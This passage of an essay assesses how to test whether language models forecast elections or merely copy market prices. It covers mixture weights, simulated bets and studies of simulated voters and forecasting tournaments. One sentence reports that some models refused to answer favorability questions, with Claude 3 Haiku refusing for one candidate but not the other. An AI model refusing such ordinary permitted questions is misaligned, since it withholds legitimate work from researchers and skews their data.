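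A fair comparison for a model without search uses an older market price, because the model couldn't have known anything recent. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares such models with both the final price on Manifold and the last price before each model's training cutoff. If nobody had placed a bet by the cutoff, the paper uses the market's starting probability, which is 50 percent unless the market's creator changes it. Beating that default doesn't show that a model can beat a crowd, so an election tester should leave out races with no trades before the cutoff.

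### Does the model earn any weight?

A model can score worse than the market and still know something the market doesn't. To find out, the tester mixes the two forecasts:

mixture = (1 − *w*) × price + *w* × model's forecast.

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. If the best mixture gives the model no weight, its forecast adds nothing to the price. Finding the best weight is a regression of the outcomes on both forecasts, with the two weights adding up to 1. Let *d* be the model's forecast minus the price, and *e* the outcome (1 or 0) minus the price. The weight with the lowest average Brier score is

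*w* = average of (*d* × *e*) ÷ average of *d*²,

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The product *d* × *e* is positive when the price turned out too low and the model was higher, or too high and the model was lower. A model that copies the price and adds random noise is as likely to miss in the wrong direction as the right one, so over many races its weight falls to about zero.

Here is an invented example with four races:

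| Race | Market price | Model | Mixture with *w* = 0.25 | Democrat won? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 75% | Yes |
| B | 60% | 90% | 67.5% | Yes |
| C | 40% | 20% | 35% | No |
| D | 30% | 60% | 37.5% | No |
| Average Brier score | 0.113 | 0.143 | 0.108 | |

The products *d* × *e* are −0.04, 0.12, 0.08 and −0.09, which add up to 0.07. The squares of *d* add up to 0.26, so the best weight for the model is 0.07 ÷ 0.26 = 0.27. The model is clearly worse than the market, but the mixture is better than either. The result is fragile, because if the Democrat had won race C, the products would have added up to −0.13 and the best weight for the model would have been zero.

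AIA Forecaster showed the same pattern on a much larger set of questions from heavily traded markets. The system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111 (lower is better), but a mixture with a third of the weight on the system scored 0.106. The researchers chose the weight for each question using only the other questions, and the 95 percent range for the system's weight was 12 to 47 percent. On the market questions in ForecastBench, the system scored better than the price and received 87 percent of the weight, with a very wide range of 42 to 100 percent.

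These figures come from backtests, and this test is especially vulnerable to leakage. A leaked result is information the price didn't contain, so even a small leak adds to the model's weight. When the researchers checked ForecastBench for leaks, removing the suspect questions changed the score by only 0.0002. That is reassuring for ForecastBench, but the most interesting result came from the other set.

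*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) also reports a positive result, in markets on whether particular words will come up in events such as companies' earnings calls. The researchers gave the model the market price, asked it to revise that price using the evidence, and then cautiously mixed its answer with the original price. The mixture consistently beat the market. This result may not carry over to elections, because predicting words suits a language model unusually well.

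Hindsight selection is also a danger if the tester chooses a mixture's weights on the same questions used to score it. Halldórsson (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets*, a master's thesis from Delft, combined Polymarket prices with several models' forecasts in one regression and placed simulated one-share bets on the result. The bets earned 9.8 cents each when the regression was fitted to the outcomes it predicted, and 0.7 cents when it predicted each market from the others. Always buying the market's favorite earned almost four times as much in total. The models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo, are well behind current ones, but the drop shows how misleading the first figure was.

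Halldórsson also found that the weights on individual models were too unstable to interpret. The models' forecasts and the price moved together too closely for the regression to separate their contributions. A tester can avoid this by averaging the models' forecasts first, or by judging only whether adding them improves the score on new questions.

When the test covers a single election night, a model also gets weight if it has a partisan lean that happens to match the national swing. To check for this, the tester can subtract the model's average disagreement from its disagreement in each race and fit the weight again. If the weight disappears, the model was only right about the national swing.

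The test needs a lot of data. Suppose a model typically differs from the market by 20 points in even races, and the best forecast gives a third of the weight to the model and the rest to the market. That forecast is 6.7 points from the market price. By the formula for comparing two forecasters, it takes about 860 independent races to have an even chance of detecting its improvement over the price. If the model differs from the market by only five points and has the same weight, it takes nearly 14,000.

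### Races with little to copy

Another approach is to look at races in which the public forecasts are poor. A forecaster who copies prices should do well in heavily traded races and badly in neglected ones, where a forecaster who reads the evidence well should have the largest advantage over the market.

Almost every House race in 2026 had a market price, since Kalshi ran a market for each of the 435 districts, according to *Reconciling District Prediction Markets and Seat-Count Buckets in U.S. Midterm Elections* (2026). But many of these markets had little money in them, and prices seem to be a weaker benchmark for House forecasts. For the 2024 elections, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average Brier score of 0.090 for the two main exchanges in 19 Senate races, slightly better than FiveThirtyEight's 0.094. On control of the House,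 FiveThirtyEight scored 0.233, better than Polymarket's 0.261. That is only weak evidence, because it comes from one event scored on many days.

The tester can divide the races into groups before the vote, for instance by whether the gap between the bid and the ask exceeds 10 cents, and compare the model with the market in each group. In Halldórsson's results, the models came closest to the market where trading was light, as expected, but they still didn't beat it there.

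A model can still copy other forecasts when a market is thin. Handicappers rate every House seat and FiftyPlusOne publishes a probability for each one, so these belong among the sources the tester removes. State legislative primaries would be a stricter test because they rarely have polls, prices or published forecasts. However, the remaining baselines, such as the incumbent's record or a count of donations, are weak. Beating them shows that the model can find and use local information, but not that it could improve on a good forecast of a Senate race.

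### Settling bets at real prices

The last test is a simple version of the virtual trader, which bets on the model's disagreements with the market. In the four invented races, the trader buys one share for each point of disagreement, on the side to which the model gives a higher probability than the market does. The trader loses $4 on race A, wins $12 on B and $8 on C, and loses $9 on D, for a profit of $7 on 100 shares. These amounts are the products *d* × *e* again, multiplied by 100. A model that gets weight in a mixture therefore also makes a profit before costs, and betting only adds a test of whether that profit exceeds the costs. If each share costs two cents more than the probability implied by the market, the profit falls to $5, and at seven cents it falls to zero.

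A fixed betting rule matters because a model that chooses its own bets can forecast well and still lose money. Ding and colleagues let each of four models stake up to $100 per match. Claude had the best Brier score of the four but lost 18 percent of the money it staked, because it bet against the bookmaker's favorite 58 percent of the time. Grok had the highest return, at 10.3 percent. But betting $100 on the bookmaker's favorite in every match, which takes no forecasting skill, would have made 10.0 percent, because favorites won more often than their odds implied.

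The researchers write that betting against the market was unprofitable for all four models, but their own figures show that Grok gained 33 percent, though it made only five such bets. The other three models lost 12 to 24 percent, which is better evidence that their disagreements with the odds contained no useful information.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing the final claims about a forecasting system with real trading on live markets. Profits calculated from recorded prices can be too high, because those prices don't show how many shares were for sale. For most testers, simulated bets at the recorded asking price, with fees and a limit on the number of shares, are a sensible compromise.

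### Why combining public evidence still counts

One objection to all these tests is that they hold language models to a standard no other forecaster meets. Poll-based forecasts also use only public information, and their makers get credit for weighting the polls well. VoteHub's model takes market prices as an input. Human forecasters also read the odds, but people don't accuse Good Judgment's panel of copying because it has seen Polymarket's.

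Weighing evidence is a skill, as the objection says. It takes judgment to discount a campaign's own poll or to notice that a market price is three days old. Paleka and colleagues accept that people can see the crowd's forecast before making their own, but point out that people have an incentive to do better than the crowd. They suggest giving models the market price and measuring how much their forecasts improve on it. That seems the fairest solution because it treats the price as evidence everyone has and gives no credit for repeating it.

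How useful a skilled combination is depends on what other forecasts are available. For a neglected House race, a model that reads local news and the district's voting history could give the best forecast available. For control of the Senate, a reader can look up the market price in a few seconds, and Murphy found that on ForecastBench's market questions the crowd's price was the most powerful single input a model could have. A chatbot that gives the same number as the market may be convenient, but it adds no information.

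Copying is also a problem when many models do it, because they all make the same mistakes. Schröder and colleagues found that averaging their seven models improved the Brier score by only 0.005 compared with a typical model. Ten chatbots that read the polls for the 2026 midterms would have shared the polls' error, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

### What each claim needs

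A claim about a model's election forecasts can be modest or ambitious, and each kind needs different evidence:

| Claim | What it means | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The model knows the result | A correct answer about an election before its training cutoff |
| Copying | The model repeats a published forecast | A live forecast that stays close to the price and follows it when the tester alters it |
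| Competent aggregation | The model combines public evidence about as well as a good statistical forecast | A live score level with a poll-based forecast from the same moment, after the tester has removed prices and other people's forecasts |
| Added information | The model knows something the price doesn't contain | A mixture that beats the price at the same minute, with the weight fixed beforehand, or a profit after costs, over several elections |
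| General forecasting ability | The skill carries over to other elections and other questions | The same advantage in different years, countries and kinds of question, with an unchanged method |

A model can match the market's live score either by copying prices or by aggregating evidence well, so a matching score doesn't by itself show that the model adds information. The World Cup models scored close to the odds, and only the test without search suggests that much of their accuracy was their own. AIA Forecaster has the strongest case for added information, but that case rests on backtests over many kinds of questions, not on elections specifically.

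With 35 Senate races, a tester can detect copying in an afternoon by altering the saved prices, whoever wins the election. Removing the prices gives reasonable evidence about aggregation once the results are in. A single election night can't show whether the model adds information beyond the market's, because the mixture test needs hundreds of independent races even when the model and the market disagree widely.

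## What tests on real elections have found

Early tests of language models on elections mostly used results the models could have read in training. In a 2023 study led by Lisa Argyle, GPT-3 received written profiles of thousands of American election survey respondents, and its answers matched their votes 90 percent of the time. Verasight, which recounts this work, objects that such a test can't separate skill from memory.

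Four more recent studies can be checked more closely. Verasight simulated voters in 14 Senate races in the 2026 midterms, and Jonaitis and colleagues, writing in *PS: Political Science & Politics*, simulated voters in that year's House elections. Neruda and colleagues reconstructed the 2021 Czech parliamentary election. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared polls with models' estimates of how many people liked Kamala Harris and Donald Trump in 2024.

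| | Verasight | Jonaitis and colleagues | Neruda and colleagues | Parikh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election | US Senate, November 3, 2026 | US House, November 3, 2026 | Czech parliament, October 2021 | US president, November 5, 2024 |
| Models' release | Before the vote | Before the vote | 2024 and 2025 | Before the vote |
| Date run | Five weeks before the vote | One week of the campaign | Years after the vote | Almost daily, July to November 2024 |
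| Information allowed | Voter profiles matched to the 2024 result and 2026 party identification | Invented biographies, memories of events and, for some voters, news | Ten facts about each of 3,880 survey respondents | The question, plus web search for some models |
| Rival | Polling averages from the same day | Polling average | Polls by three agencies from late summer 2021 | Five polls, July to October |
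| Races | 14 | One national vote | One national vote | One, with two candidates |
| Result | Error on the margin of 8.3 points, against 6.4 for the polls | Democrats ahead by 18.7, against 8.7 in the polls and about 14 in the vote | Average error of about 2.5 points per party, similar to the polls | All nine models put Harris's favorability too high |
| Remaining leaks | None of the result | None of the result | Training contamination | Possibly a few answers from after the vote |

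### Simulated voters in the 2026 midterms

Verasight's test has the strongest design of the four. The researchers started with a table of 21 million types of people that estimated how many of each live in each state. They adjusted it to match the 2024 election result and the Pew Research Center's 2026 figures on party identification, then drew 1,000 profiles per state. GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, estimated how likely the person in each profile was to vote for each candidate, and the researchers added up the answers to get a margin for each race.

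The simulation correctly predicted 9 of the 14 winners, and the polling averages predicted 10. Both leaned too Republican, the simulation by 5.7 points on average and the polls by 3.8. The researchers scored both against the incomplete returns available on November 5, so the final figures may differ slightly.

The published figures also show how much of the error came from that lean. The square of the root mean squared error equals the square of the average miss plus the variance of the misses around it. The square root of that variance is the scatter, the error that would remain if a single correction for all the races removed the lean:

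| | Root mean squared error | Average lean toward Republicans | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated voters | 8.3 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Polling averages | 6.4 | 3.8 | 5.1 |

About two thirds of the gap in squared error between the simulation and the polls comes from their difference in partisan lean, and that part depends heavily on the national swing. The simulation was 1.9 points more Republican than the polls. With the same scatter, it would have beaten the polls in a year when Republicans did at least 3.6 points better than their polls, roughly what happened in 2020. Because the 14 races shared one night's national swing, they provide only about as much evidence as two or three independent races. The simulation lost to the polls in 2026, but this is weak evidence of how the two would compare in other years.

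The polls' smaller scatter is a more general advantage, though the difference of 0.9 points is modest. Compared with a CNN survey of voters, the simulation usually got the direction of differences between groups right (the correlation was 0.79) but made them too small, which is one likely cause of its greater scatter. For example, if Democrats win 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of another, a model might estimate 60 and 40. These errors cancel if the groups are equally large. But in a state where the first group is 65 percent of voters, the true Democratic share is 56 percent and the model's estimate is 53.

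The largest errors were among young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Past behavior is least useful for predicting how these groups will vote, and a simulation matched to the 2024 result has little other information to use. Relying on the 2024 result may also explain the Republican lean, because Trump won that year and the simulation will tend to miss a swing away from Republicans.

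Verasight had found similar problems before the midterms. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), the same three authors' June report for the company, describes a simulation whose overall error was 6.6 points. The model pulled every group toward an even split, so its errors were 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. A simulated poll can therefore have a reasonable total even when its estimates for every group are poor.

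Verasight has a commercial interest in surveys of real people, and Morris, one of the authors, also makes FiftyPlusOne's poll-based forecasts. These interests matter because freezing the forecasts before the vote prevented anyone from adjusting them to the result, but it couldn't ensure that the researchers had built the best possible simulation. A company that sells simulated polls might have designed a better one, and could fairly respond by freezing its own forecasts for the next election.

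The choice of benchmark could also have changed the conclusion. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) ranked five national pollsters by their final surveys in six toss-up Senate races. The average error ranged from 2.1 points for The New York Times and Siena to 7.2 for Emerson, and every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrat. If the errors in Verasight's simulated margins followed a bell curve, their average size would be just under 7 points. A seller of simulated polls could have claimed a slight win by comparing them only with Emerson's, although Stevenson's figures cover fewer races and much later surveys. A same-day polling average is a fairer benchmark because the tester can't choose among pollsters.

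The simulation by Jonaitis and colleagues erred in the other direction. It came slightly closer to the national result than the polling average did, but only because the polls were wrong. If the polls had been exactly right, the simulation would have been off by 10 points.

The study is more useful for its comparisons within the simulation. The researchers compared their detailed voters with simulated voters who had only demographic profiles, and found that adding biographies, memories and news moved the estimate toward Democrats. They call this the correct direction because the polls also favored Democrats. They also randomly assigned some simulated voters to form their views from news while others relied on memory. The news group favored Democrats by a larger margin, though with substantial uncertainty. The random assignment makes this a sound way to measure how news affects the simulation,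 but it doesn't show whether news makes the forecast more accurate, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that their forecasts are accurate.

The two studies simulated voters in the same midterms, but one was 1.9 points more Republican than its polls and the other 10 points more Democratic. Some of that gap of almost 12 points may come from different dates and from comparing Senate races with the national House vote, but most of it probably comes from differences in design. Methods of simulating voters can therefore differ in accuracy, and a good result for one company's simulation is little evidence that another's is accurate.

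### The Czech election of 2021

Neruda and colleagues gave four OpenAI models the profiles of 3,880 people from a Czech survey, each separately. Each profile covered ten facts, such as age, education, region, income and interest in politics, and ended with the words "In the 2021 parliamentary elections, I voted for:". The models estimated each person's chance of voting and the probability that they chose each party. The researchers then added up the party probabilities, weighting each person by their chance of voting.

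The best simulations missed each party's share by about 2.5 points on average, which the researchers call comparable to high-quality pre-election polls. But the result could have been in the models' training data, because their stated cutoffs are October 2023 and June 2024, two years or more after the election. GPT-4.1 missed by 0.5 points when asked directly, so the researchers conclude that it was effectively retrieving the outcome from its training data.

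The comparison with polls also favors the simulation because the three agencies' surveys date from late summer and the election was in early October. The paper cites research that found about 370,000 voters moved from one opposition coalition to another in the final phase of the campaign, equal to roughly 7 percent of the votes cast. Another 200,000 moved to the party ANO from its potential partners. The output of a model trained on text from after the election could reflect these moves, which a poll taken before them couldn't have measured.

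Recall of the national result doesn't fully explain the findings, because it would have made all the simulated voters look alike. Instead, their answers varied plausibly with age and education, and the correlations between support for different parties resembled those in real results from Czech municipalities. For GPT-4o, support for the two opposition coalitions had a correlation of 0.76, while support for ANO and one of those coalitions had a correlation of −0.81. The researchers present this structure as their main finding and call their contribution "methodological rather than predictive". That is reasonable, although the models could also have learned the structure from analyses written after the election.

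The next Czech parliamentary election, in October 2025, offered a cleaner test because it took place after the release of all four models. Running the same profiles and code on it, with a new description of the parties, would have shown how much of the 2.5-point accuracy remains when the models can't know the result. Neruda and colleagues used a single election and list the lack of tests over time among their limitations.

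### Candidate favorability in 2024

Parikh and colleagues studied language model answers that Cen and colleagues had collected almost daily during the 2024 campaign. The models had to predict what share of voters in the November exit poll would view each candidate favorably. Parikh's team compared the answers with five polls drawn at random from an archive.

All nine models that gave usable answers overestimated Harris's favorability. The typical model estimated about 60 percent, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo estimated more than 80 percent. The estimates for Trump were closer to the polls, and whether they were too high or too low depended on the poll. Models with web search changed their answers more often but were no more accurate on average.

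This is useful evidence that models can be wrong about public opinion in the same direction, but it is weaker evidence about election forecasts, because estimating how many people like Harris is different from forecasting whether she will win. The benchmark also doesn't quite match the question. The models predicted an exit poll of people who had voted, but three of the five polls in the benchmark surveyed all adults, and one dated from more than three months before the vote. The exit poll itself would have been a better comparison.

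The estimates above 80 percent also need checking. Cen and colleagues' analysis of the data found that GPT-4o's answers about Harris implied an electorate closer to Trump's voters, which is hard to reconcile with such high favorability. Parikh and colleagues used a program to extract the percentages from free-text answers, and a program can easily pick up the wrong number because the word "unfavorable" contains "favorable". Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, but comparing a sample of the extracted numbers with the original answers would show whether it did. The paper's example, a September answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave Harris 42 percent favorable, slightly below the polls.

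Two sources of bias remain. Some models refused to answer, so the nine models may be the ones most willing to give confident numbers. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused for Harris but answered for Trump. The data also run to November 12, a week after the vote, and models with search could have read the published exit polls during that week. If the averages include it, the effect would be very small, since it is only one week out of sixteen.

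The models in this study are also several generations old. Its main lesson for newer models is that testers can't assume the direction of a model's bias. Models overestimated Harris's popularity in 2024, while in 2026 Verasight's simulation with GPT-6-sol was too Republican and the simulation by Jonaitis and colleagues was too Democratic. Testers should measure the bias in each new setup instead of applying a standard correction for left-wing bias.

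### Tournaments on questions of all kinds

Language models have a longer live record on general forecasting questions than on elections. Metaculus runs a tournament series called FutureEval, in which bots built on language models answer questions before anyone knows the outcome. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. Metaculus hides the professionals' answers so that the bots can't copy them. It picks the ten bots for the comparison by their scores on other questions, so that it can't choose whichever bots happened to do well on the shared ones.

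The score for a yes/no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for what happened, divided by the professionals' probability. Zero means a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the averages for six seasons. The last column converts each one into an example in which the professionals gave the actual outcome a 60 percent chance:

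| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 60% |

The improvement between 2025 and 2026 is large and clear, but the summer result alone doesn't establish a tie. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, which means that a gap of 0.26 points or more would be very likely even if the two teams were equally good. The gap and p-value together imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data are consistent with either team being ahead by about six points. On this scale, the final forecasts of a Democratic Senate from FiftyPlusOne (79 percent) and Polymarket (76 percent) differ by 3.9 points. A consistent difference of that size between bots and professionals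 could have gone undetected.

Individual professionals still tended to do better than individual bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals, far worse than the best ten bots.

### How many of the questions were elections?

Metaculus lists elections as one of 17 categories in the spring tournament but doesn't say how many questions were about them. If the categories were equally large, about six of the 99 questions shared with the professionals would have been about elections. Results varied so much between questions that the margin of error on six would be about 19 points either way, so only a gap as large as the one in 2025 would be detectable.

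In the spring results, the bots beat the professionals by 3.47 points on questions with a numerical answer, but lost by 2.51 on yes/no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice questions. Questions about who will win an election are yes/no or multiple-choice. On the 72 questions of these two types, the bots trailed by about 2.8 points, more than twice their overall deficit. Metaculus warns against relying on such small groups, so this gap is only a reason to be careful about applying the overall result to elections.

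Another tournament shows that a question about an election may not test the ability to forecast the vote. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, which makes one of the bots. For one Cup question, Preseen's bot read official results from Ethiopia's election in Amharic PDF files. The research was impressive, but success on that question depended on reading a count quickly, while a forecast made a month before the vote depends on judging how people will behave.

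ForecastBench provides little information about elections. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases of economic figures, share prices and armed conflicts. Those databases don't cover election results, so election questions would come mainly from the markets. Neither source gives the number of election questions.

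Good Judgment, which competes with the models, disputes the claim of parity. Its strongest objection is that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and come from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated, while the models keep improving and receive new questions. Comparing the two requires adjusting statistically for the difficulty of questions the people never answered. A new round with superforecasters, which the Forecasting Research Institute planned for the fall of 2026, would help.

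Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. This test is closer to elections because each decision has a liquid market. An AI system did about as well as the market because, according to its own explanations, it drew on market data. For one decision, it "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The World Cup studies found the same dependence on odds.

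General forecasting skill may carry over to elections, since they also require finding past cases, weighing sources and avoiding overconfidence, and they come with far more public evidence than most tournament questions. But much of the uncertainty just before a vote is polling error, and reading more articles that rely on the same polls doesn't reduce it. A bot that weighs the evidence as well as a professional would probably do well, but only about as well as poll-based forecasts and markets.

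Claims about trading profits don't settle the question either. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a founder's claim that an AI system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. If the claim is accurate, it is evidence of some advantage, but not necessarily in forecasting elections, because Kalshi offers bets on many other things. Founders whose systems lost money are also much less likely to talk about them.

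### No race-by-race scores for the midterms

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published race-by-race scores for language models that forecast the midterms directly. Verasight's work comes closest, but it scores the margins predicted from simulated voters, not a model's own probability that a candidate will win.

The other scorecards don't cover language models. Morris graded statistical forecasts, race handicappers and prediction markets, and Good Judgment compared its panel with Polymarket. Wheeler's ten chatbots also predicted how many governorships each party would hold, and their answers ranged from 24 to 27 for the Democrats. But a total doesn't show which states a chatbot expected each party to win, and it can be right because two wrong calls cancel out.

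Some forecasts that could fill this gap may already exist. In August, Preseen had a public forecast on whether Abdul El-Sayed would win Michigan's Senate race. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is an example of a usable record. It lists probabilities and written reasons from three AI forecasting systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, next to forecasts by experts and the Metaculus community, and notes that the forecasts' dates differ.

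A company that saved its forecasts for every Senate race before November 3 could publish them now, and outsiders could score them against market prices from the same times. The company would have to release all of its forecasts, including the wrong ones, with evidence of when it made them.
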